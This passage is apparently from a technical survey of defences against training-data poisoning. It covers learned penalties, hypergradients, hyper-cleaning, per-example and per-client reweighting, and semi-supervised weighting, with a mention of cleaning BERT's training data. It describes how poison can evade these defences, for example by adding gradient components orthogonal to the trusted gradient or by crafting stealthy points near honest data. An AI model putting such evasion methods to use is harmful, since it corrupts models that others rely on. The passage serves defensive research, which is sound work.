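Both players need gradients of the trusted loss through the whole training run. For the inverter detector, the gradient could come from the condition for an exact minimum, but training a network that far can be prohibitively slow. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead use reverse-mode differentiation, a form of unrolling, over $T$ training steps, which need not converge.

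The forward pass is ordinary gradient descent,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, \lambda),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $L$ now includes the penalty. The algorithm stores every $\theta_t$. The backward pass keeps a vector $a$, the derivative of the trusted loss with respect to the parameters at the current step, and a running total $g$, which ends up as the hypergradient. It starts from $a = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{trusted}}(\theta_T)$ and $g = 0$. For $t = T-1$ down to 0, it computes

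$$g \leftarrow g - \eta\,\big(\nabla^2_{\lambda\theta} L\big)\,a, \qquad a \leftarrow \big(I - \eta\,\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L\big)\,a,$$

with the second derivatives taken at $\theta_t$, and with the old $a$ used to update $g$. The change in $g$ is the effect that $\lambda$ had on the final loss through step $t$ alone. For this penalty it is simply $-\eta\,\theta_t\cdot a$. The change in $a$ carries the derivative back from $\theta_{t+1}$ to $\theta_t$. The same backward pass gives the attacker's gradient if the features of the poisoned examples take the place of $\lambda$. The algorithm then moves $\lambda$ downhill and the poison uphill, clips both to their permitted ranges, and trains again.

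The Hessian appears only in a product with a vector $a$. That product equals the gradient of $a\cdot\nabla_\theta L$ with $a$ held constant, so the algorithm never has to store the Hessian.

The approximation becomes more accurate as $T$ increases. Consider the example of the mean with the third point at 8, $\lambda = 1$, a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero. Two steps reach a value of 1.63, and the backward pass gives a hypergradient of −0.054. Ten steps give −0.87, and the exact hypergradient is −0.92. The two-step estimate has the right sign but is 17 times too small. The researchers warn, however, that longer runs can also overfit the trusted set.

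The methods' computational requirements grow differently. In the table, $d$ is the number of model parameters, $q$ the number of outer variables, $K$ the number of steps to convergence, and $\kappa$ the condition number of the Hessian, which is large when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others.

| Method | Time | Memory | Needs a converged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion of the Hessian | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | yes |
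| Conjugate gradients | $(K+\sqrt{\kappa})\,d$ | $q+d$ | yes |
| Reverse mode | $Td$ | $q+Td$ | no |
| Forward mode | $qTd$ | $qd$ | no |

Conjugate gradients solves the linear system in the hypergradient formula iteratively. During training, forward mode computes how every outer variable affects the parameters, so it needs no backward pass or stored history.

The smaller network in the experiments has 25,393 parameters and trains for 700 steps. The attacker optimises 350 images of 784 pixels at a time, which gives 274,400 outer variables. Based on the table, forward mode would have to store about 7 billion numbers, compared with about 18 million for reverse mode. Nearly all of the outer variables are the attacker's. For a defender tuning only one penalty, $q = 1$, and forward mode takes about as long as reverse mode and needs far less memory.

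None of these methods guarantees the best solution. The bilevel problem is strongly NP-hard and generally non-convex even when the inner problem is convex, so gradient steps find at best a local saddle point. The defender could check a single penalty with a grid search, but nobody can search 274,400 pixel values that way. A better attack than the one found may therefore exist, which weakens the claim that these methods measure the worst case.

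### The experiments

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used three two-class image problems: 0 against 8 from MNIST's handwritten digits, trousers against pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes against frogs from CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training images. The trusted set had 500 images for the first two problems and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced between 0 and 1,750 training images (up to 35%) in batches of 350. Each poisoned image began as a copy of a training image with its label flipped, and the attacker then optimised the pixels. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

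For logistic regression, the researchers compared four ways of setting the penalty:

| Penalty | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | low | rises steeply |
| Tuned once on clean data | low | rises steeply |
| Large and fixed | higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | rises moderately |
| Learned on the trusted set | about as low as with no penalty | rises moderately, to about the level of the large fixed penalty |

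The large fixed penalty is a useful control, of a kind the inverter experiments lacked. Under heavy poisoning, learning the penalty worked no better than choosing a large one. Learning it helps a defender who does not know whether an attack is under way, because it avoids the drawbacks of a large penalty when there is no attack. Tuning the penalty once on clean data and then leaving it alone gave little protection (second row), which matters in practice.

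The learned penalty grew as the amount of poison grew, and then levelled off. In the 2021 experiments, which used 512 training images, 171 trusted images and up to 16.6% poison, the penalty also grew, and the parameters shrank towards zero as it did. The test error stopped rising once the penalty was large enough. In the example of the mean, the penalty grows in the same way when the attacker does not expect the defender to respond. Moving the outlier from 8 to 80 raises the best $\lambda$ from 6.3 to 71.7.

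The results were similar when the researchers penalised the absolute values of the parameters instead of their squares. This is a little surprising, because the absolute-value penalty does not necessarily make a model stable the way the squared penalty does. The researchers attribute the protection in both cases to choosing the penalty's strength using trusted data.

A defended model can have a lower error and still differ from the model that clean data would have produced. The researchers listed the pixels with the largest coefficients before and after each attack. For every penalty, the two lists overlapped less as the amount of poison increased. The overlap with the learned penalty was generally between the overlaps with no penalty and with a large one.

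### Neural networks and separate penalties for each layer

The networks had two hidden layers, with 25,393 parameters for the MNIST problems and 198,785 for CIFAR-10. Regularisation helped them more than it helped logistic regression, which the researchers attribute to the greater freedom a flexible model gives an attacker. Under attack, the error rose significantly without a penalty but only moderately with a learned one. On clean data, the learned penalty gave a lower error than either no penalty or a large fixed one. Under heavy poisoning, it did slightly worse than the large fixed penalty, so the algorithm evidently had not found the best penalty.

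The researchers also gave each layer its own penalty, which raised the number of outer variables from one to three. The test error hardly changed, but the three values are interesting as a diagnosis. As poisoning began, the penalties on the second hidden layer and the output layer grew faster than that on the first layer, which suggests that the attack worked mainly through the later layers. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's penalty began to climb faster at about 20% poisoning, and under the strongest attacks the effect looked more even across the network.

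### The size of the trusted set

A larger trusted set did not always help. With a learned penalty on logistic regression, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on both MNIST problems, but a higher one on CIFAR-10. A larger set can also help the attacker, who in this threat model optimises the poison on the trusted examples, because poison fitted to only a few examples does less damage to new data. This is a reason to keep the trusted set secret, but not evidence that a defender should collect fewer clean examples when the attacker cannot see them.

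As with the inverter detector, a baseline trained only on the trusted set is missing. Telling a 0 from an 8 is easy, and 500 verified images may be enough.

### Why cross-validation cannot replace the trusted set

The usual way to choose a penalty is cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts, trains on all but one and tests on the part left out. If the data contain poison, so do the parts used for testing, and a penalty can score well because the resulting model predicts the poisoned examples.

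Adding poison can make cross-validation lower the penalty when it should raise it. If the training data are 1, 1.2 and 8, and the attacker planted the 8, leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error chooses a penalty of 2.53, which gives a fitted value of 1.84. If the attacker plants a second 8, the penalty falls to 0.95 and the fitted value rises to 3.68. This happens because when cross-validation leaves out one 8, the other is still in the training data and pulls the fitted value towards it. A defender who chooses the penalty to match a trusted value of 1.1 raises it from 6.3 to 12.5 when the second 8 is added, and the fitted value stays at 1.1.

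### Stealthy poison in regression

In the 2026 regression study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker has less knowledge and knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacker optimises a weighted combination of the damage to an undefended model and the risk of detection. Changing the weight gradually moves the poison from obvious outliers to points close to the honest data.

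The researchers tried these attacks on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. They tested the Huber loss and TRIM, which is Jagielski and colleagues' method of refitting to the records with the smallest errors. They also tested SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients, and Proda, which fits models to many random groups of points and keeps the points that the best model predicts well. Most of these defences helped when there was little poison and did worse as it increased. Against the stealthiest attacks, most produced a larger error than using no defence. The Huber loss did poorly on every data set except the appliance data.

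These defences flag points that fit badly, but enough poison can make the honest points fit worse than the poisoned ones. Carnerero Cano's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, defines a model's "poisonability" as the number of poisoned points at which honest and poisoned points have the same average error. Beyond that number, a filter based on error starts to remove mainly honest data. In one artificial example in the 2026 study, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the number of poisoned points.

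Two defences, DUTI and BayesClean, did better. DUTI looks for the training points that most affect the error on a small trusted set, so it does not depend on poison being unusual. It performed well on three of the four data sets but poorly on house prices. BayesClean, the researchers' own method, needs no trusted set. It estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects points outside the resulting interval. It beat most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned. The study did not test a penalty learned on trusted data, so it is unknown how well such a penalty would withstand stealthy attacks on regression.

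### What a few outer variables can correct

Varying one penalty produces a single curve of models, and the trusted set only selects a point on that curve. Several hundred examples are plenty for selecting that point, and the method adds little to a training procedure that probably includes a penalty already. The image experiments are good evidence that the method reduces the damage from broad attacks that work by making parameters large.

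But more trusted data cannot add models to the curve. With the third point at −3, every penalty gives a fitted value between −0.27 and 0, so the defender cannot reach 1.1, however precisely they estimate it from the trusted set. Adding a few more penalties, such as one per layer, gives the defender more models to choose from, but the penalties still treat honest and poisoned examples the same way.

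Targeted attacks and backdoors can leave the trusted loss almost unchanged, so the defender may have no reason to adjust the penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks and left targeted ones to future work. They also note that more specialised methods could use the trusted set differently. One such method is data hyper-cleaning, which learns a weight for each training example. In the example, giving the −3 a weight of zero leaves a mean of exactly 1.1.

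## Learning a weight for every training example

In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) tested data hyper-cleaning on mislabelled images. In their scenario, someone has a data set with many wrong labels and can check only some of them. The checked examples become the trusted set, and each unchecked example gets a weight.

### Data hyper-cleaning

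With $\ell_i$ for the loss on untrusted example $i$ and $N$ for the number of untrusted examples, the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda}\; L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\theta_T(\lambda)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le 1,\;\; \sum_i \lambda_i \le R,$$

where $\theta_T(\lambda)$ is the model after $T$ steps of gradient descent on $\frac1N\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i(\theta)$. After each update of the weights, the algorithm restores the limit $R$ on their sum. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every weight and clipping the results to between 0 and 1, so that many small weights become exactly zero. At the end, the researchers discard the examples with zero weight and retrain on the others together with the trusted set.

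The hypergradient comes from the backward pass through training described for the regularisation penalty. For example weights it takes a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial\lambda_i} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\cdot a_{t+1}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $a_{t+1}$ is the derivative of the final trusted loss with respect to the parameters after step $t$. Each term measures how much example $i$'s contribution to the update at one step changed the final trusted loss. If these contributions lowered that loss overall, the sum is positive, so the derivative with respect to the example's weight is negative and gradient descent raises the weight.

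Franceschi and colleagues took 5,000 untrusted and 5,000 trusted images of handwritten digits from MNIST and gave 2,500 of the untrusted images wrong labels. The model was a linear classifier. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well the method found the wrong labels.

| Training data | Test accuracy (%) | F1 for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, uncleaned | 87.74 | – |
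| Cleaned with R = 1,000 | 90.07 | 0.914 |
| Cleaned with R = 1,500 | 90.06 | 0.924 |
| Cleaned with R = 2,000 | 90.00 | 0.921 |
| Cleaned with R = 2,500 | 90.09 | 0.922 |
| Correctly labelled examples only | 90.46 | 1 |

Cleaning recovers about 85% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, and the choice of $R$ hardly matters. Half of the labels are wrong, so discarding every untrusted example would give an F1 of 0.67. Cleaning scores 0.92. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean finding 2,300 of the 2,500 wrong labels and discarding 200 good examples by mistake. The algorithm discarded mostly mislabelled images at first and later some correct ones too, and the test accuracy kept improving as it did so.

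The trusted set in this experiment is as large as the untrusted one, and the researchers concede that the set-up may not be realistic. They also leave out the obvious control, a classifier trained on the 5,000 trusted images alone. This control would probably have come close to the best possible result in the table, which comes from 7,500 correctly labelled images, only 50% more.

In a similar test with half of the labels corrupted, *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) reduced the computation in the backward pass by keeping only the last few terms of the sum. It used a sigmoid function to turn an unrestricted number into each weight, so no weight reached zero, and it counted an example as corrupted if its weight was below 0.047. An F1 score therefore depends partly on a cut-off that the researcher chooses.

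### Looking one step ahead

Hyper-cleaning retrains the model for every update of the example weights, which is too slow for a large network. The method in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) instead chooses new weights at every training step. The network trains on small batches as usual. For each batch, the algorithm calculates which examples would lower the trusted loss if the network took one step on them.

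Let $g_i = \nabla\ell_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of example $i$ in the batch, and $v = \nabla L_{\text{trusted}}(\theta)$ the gradient of the trusted loss. A trial step with weights $\epsilon_i$ leads to

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha\sum_i \epsilon_i\, g_i.$$

The chain rule gives the effect of a small weight on the trusted loss after this step:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\epsilon_i} L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, v\cdot g_i.$$

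Training on an example lowers the trusted loss if the example's gradient $g_i$ points in a similar direction to the trusted gradient $v$. The algorithm uses $v\cdot g_i$ as the example's score, replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the total so that the weights in the batch sum to 1. It then takes the real training step with these weights. The full hypergradient is a sum over training steps, and the algorithm keeps only one term of it. Ren and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as long as usual.

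In a layer of a neural network, the score has two factors: how similar the layer's inputs are for the training example and the trusted example, and how similar the changes to the layer's output are that would reduce each example's loss. A cat labelled "dog" resembles the trusted cats, but reducing its loss requires the opposite change, so its score is negative. An unusual image that resembles nothing in the trusted set gets a score near zero even if its label is correct.

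In the example of the mean, the fitted value is 3.4 and the trusted value is 1.1, so $v = 2.3$. The gradients of the points 1, 1.2 and 8 are 2.4, 2.2 and −4.6. Their scores are 5.52, 5.06 and −10.58. The resulting weights are 0.52, 0.48 and 0, which exclude the outlier immediately.

The outlier can also regain weight. Suppose training has brought the fitted value down to 1.0, slightly below the trusted value. Now $v = -0.1$ and the gradients are 0, −0.2 and −7. The outlier's gradient has the right sign and is far larger than the others, so the outlier gets 97% of the weight. A step of size 0.1 then moves the fitted value to 1.68, much further from the trusted value than before. The weight measures how useful an example's gradient is at the current step, so a high weight does not mean that the example is clean.

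Ren and colleagues prove that the trusted loss never rises if the step size is small enough. The example shows that this guarantee can fail once the algorithm rescales the weights. Rescaled weights sum to 1 even when the trusted gradient is almost zero, so the steps do not shrink as the model approaches the trusted value. Lowering the step size during training, as Ren and colleagues do in their experiments, limits this problem.

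### How much the trusted images contributed

Ren and colleagues tested two kinds of label noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels wrong. With uniform noise, a label could change to any other class. With background noise, all the wrong labels were changed to the same class, as can happen when annotators overlook an object and mark the image as background. The trusted set had 1,000 images, except in the background test on CIFAR-10, where it had 100. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The experiments used a different network for each kind of noise, so only figures within a column are comparable.

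| Training method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Noisy data, equal weights | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Noisy data, random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Equal weights, then further training on trusted images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| One-step look-ahead | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

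The first row is the control that the inverter, regularisation and hyper-cleaning experiments lack. It shows that a few hundred trusted images are too few to train an image classifier from scratch.

The random weights in the third row are drawn without using the data or the trusted set, yet with uniform noise on CIFAR-10 they come within one point of the look-ahead, which weakens the case for the method. The researchers suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. Uniform errors push the network in different directions and largely cancel out, so it can do well by not memorising them. Background errors all push it in the same direction, and the look-ahead then beats random weights by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. The trusted set therefore matters most when the errors push the network in the same direction, as an attacker's would.

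A simpler method gives much of that advantage. Ren and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, then continued it on the trusted images, and obtained 85.2% and 55.2% with background noise. The look-ahead did better by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

The method needed only a small trusted set. In another background test on CIFAR-10, cutting the set to 15 images across all ten classes lowered accuracy by only about two points, and using more than 100 images did not improve it further. Further training on the trusted images needed about 1,000 of them to match the method's accuracy. The researchers conclude that in their method the trusted set acts more like a regulariser than a source of training data.

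These experiments are much closer to a defender's situation than the hyper-cleaning experiments were. Franceschi and colleagues had one trusted example for every untrusted one, and *SGHA* had about two for every five. Ren and colleagues had roughly one for every 45 with their larger trusted set and one for every 450 with their smaller one.

### Replacing free weights by a function of the loss

The weights of the look-ahead can change abruptly from one step to the next. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, learn a function that takes an example's current loss and returns its weight:

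$$\lambda_i = V\big(\ell_i(\theta);\,\phi\big).$$

$V$ is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units and an output between 0 and 1. Its parameters $\phi$ are the outer variables, and there are about 300 of them regardless of the number of training examples.

Earlier researchers had designed functions by hand to turn an example's loss into a weight, and their designs contradicted each other. Some lowered the weight as the loss rose, because a high loss can mean that the label is wrong. Others raised it, because a high loss often marks a rare class that the model has yet to learn. A data set with both wrong labels and rare classes needs something in between. The function that Shu and colleagues learned matched the earlier designs for each problem. Its weights fell as the loss rose when 40% of the labels were wrong, and rose with the loss when one class had 100 times as many examples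 as another.

The algorithm first makes a trial step for the classifier, then updates $\phi$, and finally takes the real step with the new weights. The update of $\phi$ is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat v\cdot g_i)\,\frac{\partial V(\ell_i;\phi)}{\partial\phi},$$

where $n$ is the batch size, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes and $\hat v$ is the trusted gradient after the trial step. The score is nearly the same as in the look-ahead, but it no longer sets the example's weight directly. It raises or lowers the function near that example's loss. If most examples with a loss of about 5 pull against the trusted gradient, the function falls around 5, and every example with such a loss loses weight. Because many examples share each adjustment, one odd batch has less effect, and Shu and colleagues found that their weights changed more steadily than those of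 the look-ahead.

The function gives the same weight to any two examples with the same loss. A correctly labelled image of a rare class and a mislabelled image of a common one may both have the same high loss, for example. *CMW-Net* (2022) reduces this problem by also taking the class into account. The limit matters more for security, because poison with the same losses as honest data gets the same weights, no matter how good the trusted set is. The stealthy attacks on regression exploited much the same weakness in defences that flag badly fitting points.

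### Results since 2025

Researchers now use hyper-cleaning mainly to compare optimisation methods. For example, *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) uses 50,000 MNIST images, ten times as many as the original experiment, with 50% label noise. It compares the loss on the trusted set and the test accuracy of several ways of approximating the hypergradient. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under the Uniform Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes a hyper-cleaning task in its tests of a method that chooses its own step sizes. Overall, the method performed about as well as carefully tuned ones, which would save a defender some trial and error.

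The largest increase in scale is from linear classifiers to BERT, a language model from 2018. Liao and colleagues clean its training data with a hypergradient that keeps some of the curvature ignored by the one-step look-ahead. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the matrix of second derivatives has about 348 billion entries. They approximate it by combining two 768-by-768 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Together these have only 1.2 million entries, and they are easy to invert. On BERT, this took only a little more memory than a method without curvature and less than the usual iterative solvers. Across their experiments, it consistently outperformed one-step methods.

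This is good progress on the optimisation, but random label errors are a much weaker test than optimised poison, which can exploit the model, the trusted set and the weighting method.

The look-ahead scores an example only by the part of its gradient that lies along the trusted gradient $v$, so an attacker can add any component orthogonal to $v$ without changing the score. Suppose the model has two parameters and $v = (1, 0)$. An honest example with the gradient $(1, 0)$ and a poisoned one with the gradient $(1, 5)$ both score 1, so each gets half of the weight. Their combined gradient is $(1, 2.5)$, and the step moves the second parameter two and a half times as far as the first, in a direction the attacker chose. In a network with a million parameters, the attacker has 999,999 independent directions orthogonal to $v$ to use. The weights would respond only if the attack later changed the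 trusted loss.

### Weights that overfit the trusted set

In *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026) analyse overfitting in the outer problem by splitting the error of the hypergradient into bias and variance. The bias comes from imperfect computation, such as stopping the inner training early. The variance comes from the data, because a different random trusted set would have given a different hypergradient. Earlier theory dealt almost entirely with the bias.

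For differentiation through the training steps, and with $m_u$ untrusted and $m_t$ trusted examples, they prove that the variance is at most

$$2M^2\left(\frac{(1+L/\mu)^2}{m_u} + \frac{1}{m_t}\right).$$

$M$ limits how fast the losses can change, $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the inner loss. The bound does not depend on the number of training steps, so a more exact computation cannot lower it. With $L/\mu = 10$, 50,000 untrusted examples and 100 trusted ones, the first term in the brackets is 0.0024 and the second is 0.01, so the small trusted set is the main source of the variance. The bound requires a strongly convex inner problem, so it is only a guide for neural networks.

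Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect in a regression with five input variables and two penalties. They randomly divided the data into training and validation sets 100 times, and the hypergradients varied widely. Since this happens with only two outer variables, it probably also happens with thousands of example weights.

Their remedy is to average the hypergradient over $U$ different splits of the data, as in cross-validation. This divides the bound on the variance by $U$ if the splits are independent, although splits of one data set always overlap. They report better hypergradients in several tasks, including hyper-cleaning.

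This remedy is of little use to a defender against poisoning. The analysis assumes that the training and validation data come from the same distribution and are interchangeable, but a defender cannot move unchecked examples into the trusted set. If the defender keeps the untrusted data fixed and splits only the trusted set into equal parts, the average of the parts' hypergradients is exactly the hypergradient of the whole trusted set, so the defender gains nothing. It is more practical to reduce the number of outer variables, as *Meta-Weight-Net* does, or to hold out some trusted examples and stop adjusting the weights when the loss on them starts to rise.

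### Inner problems with many solutions

Much of the theory assumes that the inner problem has a unique solution, which is usually not true for large neural networks. *Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Liu and Luo, 2025) is a recent example of work that makes this assumption. A large network may even fit every training example perfectly, including the mislabelled ones, in which case the example weights lose their effect.

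A model with two parameters shows how. It predicts $\theta_1$ for record A, whose value is 1, and $\theta_1+\theta_2$ for record B, whose poisoned value is 8. The inner loss is

$$\tfrac{\lambda_A}{2}(\theta_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_B}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-8)^2.$$

For any positive weights, the best fit is $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 7$, with no error on either record. A trusted record has the same input as B and the correct value 1.1. The model predicts 8 for it, so the outer loss is $\tfrac12(6.9)^2 = 23.8$. Lowering $\lambda_B$ from 1 to 0.001 changes neither the fit nor the outer loss, so the hypergradient is zero.

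At $\lambda_B = 0$, record B drops out of the inner loss, so $\theta_2$ can take any value. The outer loss is zero if $\theta_2 = 0.1$ but still 23.8 if $\theta_2$ stays at 7, so it is undefined until we specify which inner solution to use. If we use the one with the lowest outer loss, the outer loss jumps from 23.8 to zero when $\lambda_B$ reaches zero. Shi and colleagues point out that such jumps are possible even when the inner loss is convex, as it is here.

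A small penalty on the parameters restores a unique solution in this example. Stopping training early also makes the weights matter again, because the model fits heavily weighted examples sooner. The one-step look-ahead avoids the difficulty because it considers only how the weights affect the next training step. This may help explain why it works on large networks despite being a crude approximation.

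In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) address the problem by using the inner solution with the lowest trusted loss to define the outer loss. If two inner solutions tie for the lowest trusted loss, a small change in the weights can switch the choice from one to the other, which leaves a kink in the outer loss where the hypergradient does not exist. They prove that the outer loss is differentiable if the best solution is unique and the inner solutions form a smooth, connected set. The usual hypergradient formula then still holds, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse Hessian. The pseudoinverse inverts the Hessian only in the directions in which the inner loss curves.

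Their algorithm draws $N$ random models with a low inner loss, selects the one with the lowest trusted loss and computes the hypergradient there. The squared error of the selection is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to $N^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the number of directions in which the inner solution can move freely, and the second depends on how the algorithm draws the models. Halving the first term requires $2^k$ times as many samples. Drawing that many is impossible for a large network, so Masiha and colleagues use a cheaper version for language models. They report that selecting a solution before computing the hypergradient gave better test performance on MNIST hyper-cleaning than standard hypergradient and penalty methods.

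This remedy makes overfitting more likely when the defender has few trusted examples. In the example with records A and B, choosing $\theta_2 = 0.1$ fits a parameter directly to the trusted record. If a network has thousands of free directions, selecting the best solution can amount to training on the trusted set, which the nested problems were supposed to avoid.

### Weights for whole contributors

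If the data come from a limited number of contributors, the defender can learn one weight for each contributor. Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026) do this in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, where a server trains a shared model for several clients, such as hospitals or companies. Each client sends the server one batch of synthetic or processed data in place of its private records. Some clients may send data that favour one group of people over another, through malice or carelessness. Because the clients and server communicate only once, the server cannot ask for corrections or watch how a client behaves over time.

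The server's weights are at least zero and sum to 1. In each round, the server fits the model to the weighted data, computes the hypergradient by implicit differentiation and adjusts the weights. It also limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's decision score, so that the score depends less on the group. Wu and colleagues report fairer models with little loss of accuracy, even when more than half of the clients were unreliable. A trusted set provides a standard that does not depend on the majority of clients. Defences that compare clients with the median usually fail when most clients are unreliable, because the median client is then unreliable too.

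A few client weights are much easier to learn from a small trusted set than thousands of example weights, but they are less precise. The server cannot down-weight a client's poisoned records without also down-weighting all its clean ones, so an attacker could hide a few poisoned records in a large and useful contribution.

The trusted set in this defence is small, for example 0.5% of the size of a client's data, but the server needs one for every client, drawn from the same distribution as that client's original data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always be feasible. In federated learning, clients train on their own devices and send only model updates, and the server is not supposed to hold any client data. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) agree that a trusted set can help against malicious updates, but argue that it breaks this principle.

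A server that cannot sample every client may end up with a skewed trusted set. Suppose two honest clients have data with averages of 1 and 3, and the correct overall average is 2. If nine tenths of the trusted examples resemble the first client's data and the rest resemble the second's, the trusted average is 1.2. The server then minimises the trusted loss by giving the first client a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. This nearly excludes an honest client and produces an estimate of 1.2, whereas equal weights would give the correct value of 2.

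Skew also affects the weights of single examples. At the start of training, a classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1. For the bias terms of its output layer, the look-ahead's score for an example then works out to

$$s - 0.1,$$

where $s$ is the share of the trusted set that belongs to the example's labelled class. If cats make up 5% of the trusted set, every image labelled "cat" scores −0.05 on these terms, whether or not the label is correct. The other parameters compare the images themselves and can outweigh this, but the skew pushes in the same direction for the whole class. Shu and colleagues and *CMW-Net* accordingly require a trusted set with balanced classes as well as clean labels.

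Even a balanced trusted set is only a sample, so it can be biased. When there was no label noise, Ren and colleagues' method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which they attribute to bias in the small subset used to set the weights.

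## Weighting unlabelled examples in semi-supervised learning

In semi-supervised learning, the untrusted examples have no labels, so the model has to guess them. A wrong guess harms training much as a wrong label does, and researchers have also weighted examples to limit this harm.

### How a model learns without labels

Current methods combine pseudo-labels with a consistency loss. A pseudo-label is the class that the model currently predicts for an unlabelled example, which is then treated as a real label in training. A consistency loss penalises the model for classifying altered versions of the same example differently.

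Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how the popular method FixMatch does both. For each unlabelled image, the algorithm makes a slightly altered copy, for example by flipping or cropping it, and takes the model's most likely class for this copy as the pseudo-label. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, the algorithm skips the image for now. Otherwise it distorts the image heavily and trains the model to give the distorted copy the same label. The total loss is

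$$L_{\text{labelled}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{u}\ell_u(\theta),$$

where $\ell_u$ is the loss on unlabelled example $u$ and a single number $\lambda$ sets the weight of all the unlabelled examples.

On CIFAR-10, FixMatch reaches about 95% accuracy with 250 labelled images, or 25 per class. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, reports that a similar network trained with all 50,000 labels reaches about 96%.

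The saving from using unlabelled data depends on nobody examining it closely. As Carlini points out, a developer who paid people to inspect every example might as well pay them to label it. Developers often scrape unlabelled data from the internet, in one case a billion images from Instagram.

### One weight per unlabelled example

Ren, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *Not All Unlabeled Data are Equal*, replace the single $\lambda$ with a weight $\lambda_u$ for each unlabelled example. They divide the labelled data into a training set and a held-out set, which serves as the trusted set:

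$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L_{\text{held-out}}\big(\theta^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{labelled}}(\theta) + \sum_u \lambda_u\,\ell_u(\theta).$$

The inner problem trains on the labelled examples and the weighted unlabelled ones. The outer problem lowers the weight of an unlabelled example if fitting its pseudo-label makes the model worse on the held-out set.

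To update the weights, the researchers use the influence function, a statistical measure of how much a fitted model depends on one example. At the inner minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero. Raising $\lambda_u$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\nabla\ell_u$ to that gradient, so the parameters must move by some $\Delta$ to bring it back to zero. With $H$ for the Hessian of the training loss, this requires approximately

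$$H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla\ell_u = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_u.$$

Multiplying the movement per unit of weight by the gradient of the held-out loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{held-out}}}{\partial\lambda_u} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{held-out}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_u.$$

This is the hypergradient from implicit differentiation, with example weights as the outer variables. Neural networks do not meet the assumptions behind implicit differentiation, so Ren, Yeh and Schwing rely on their own results and on earlier experiments in which influence functions remained accurate.

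Their algorithm trains the network for 100 steps, updates the weights of one batch of unlabelled examples, and repeats. To make $H$ small enough to invert exactly, they assume that only the last layer can change, which has about 1,300 of the 1.5 million parameters in their image network. They also found a way to compute a separate gradient for every example in a batch, over the whole network, in 0.94 seconds, compared with 18 seconds when computing them one at a time.

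The exact inverse added little accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the test error was 4.43% with the exact inverse and 4.51% with the identity matrix, which is the approximation used in the one-step look-ahead. An iterative approximation that covered a few more layers was 4.6 times slower than the exact inverse and had an error of 4.85%. The step size for the weights mattered much more. With 4,000 labels, making it ten times larger raised the validation error from 3.4% to 6.2%.

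### Results and the number of labels

The researchers added weights to FixMatch and to UDA, an earlier method that also combines guessed labels with distorted images. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The unweighted FixMatch figures are from the researchers' own runs.

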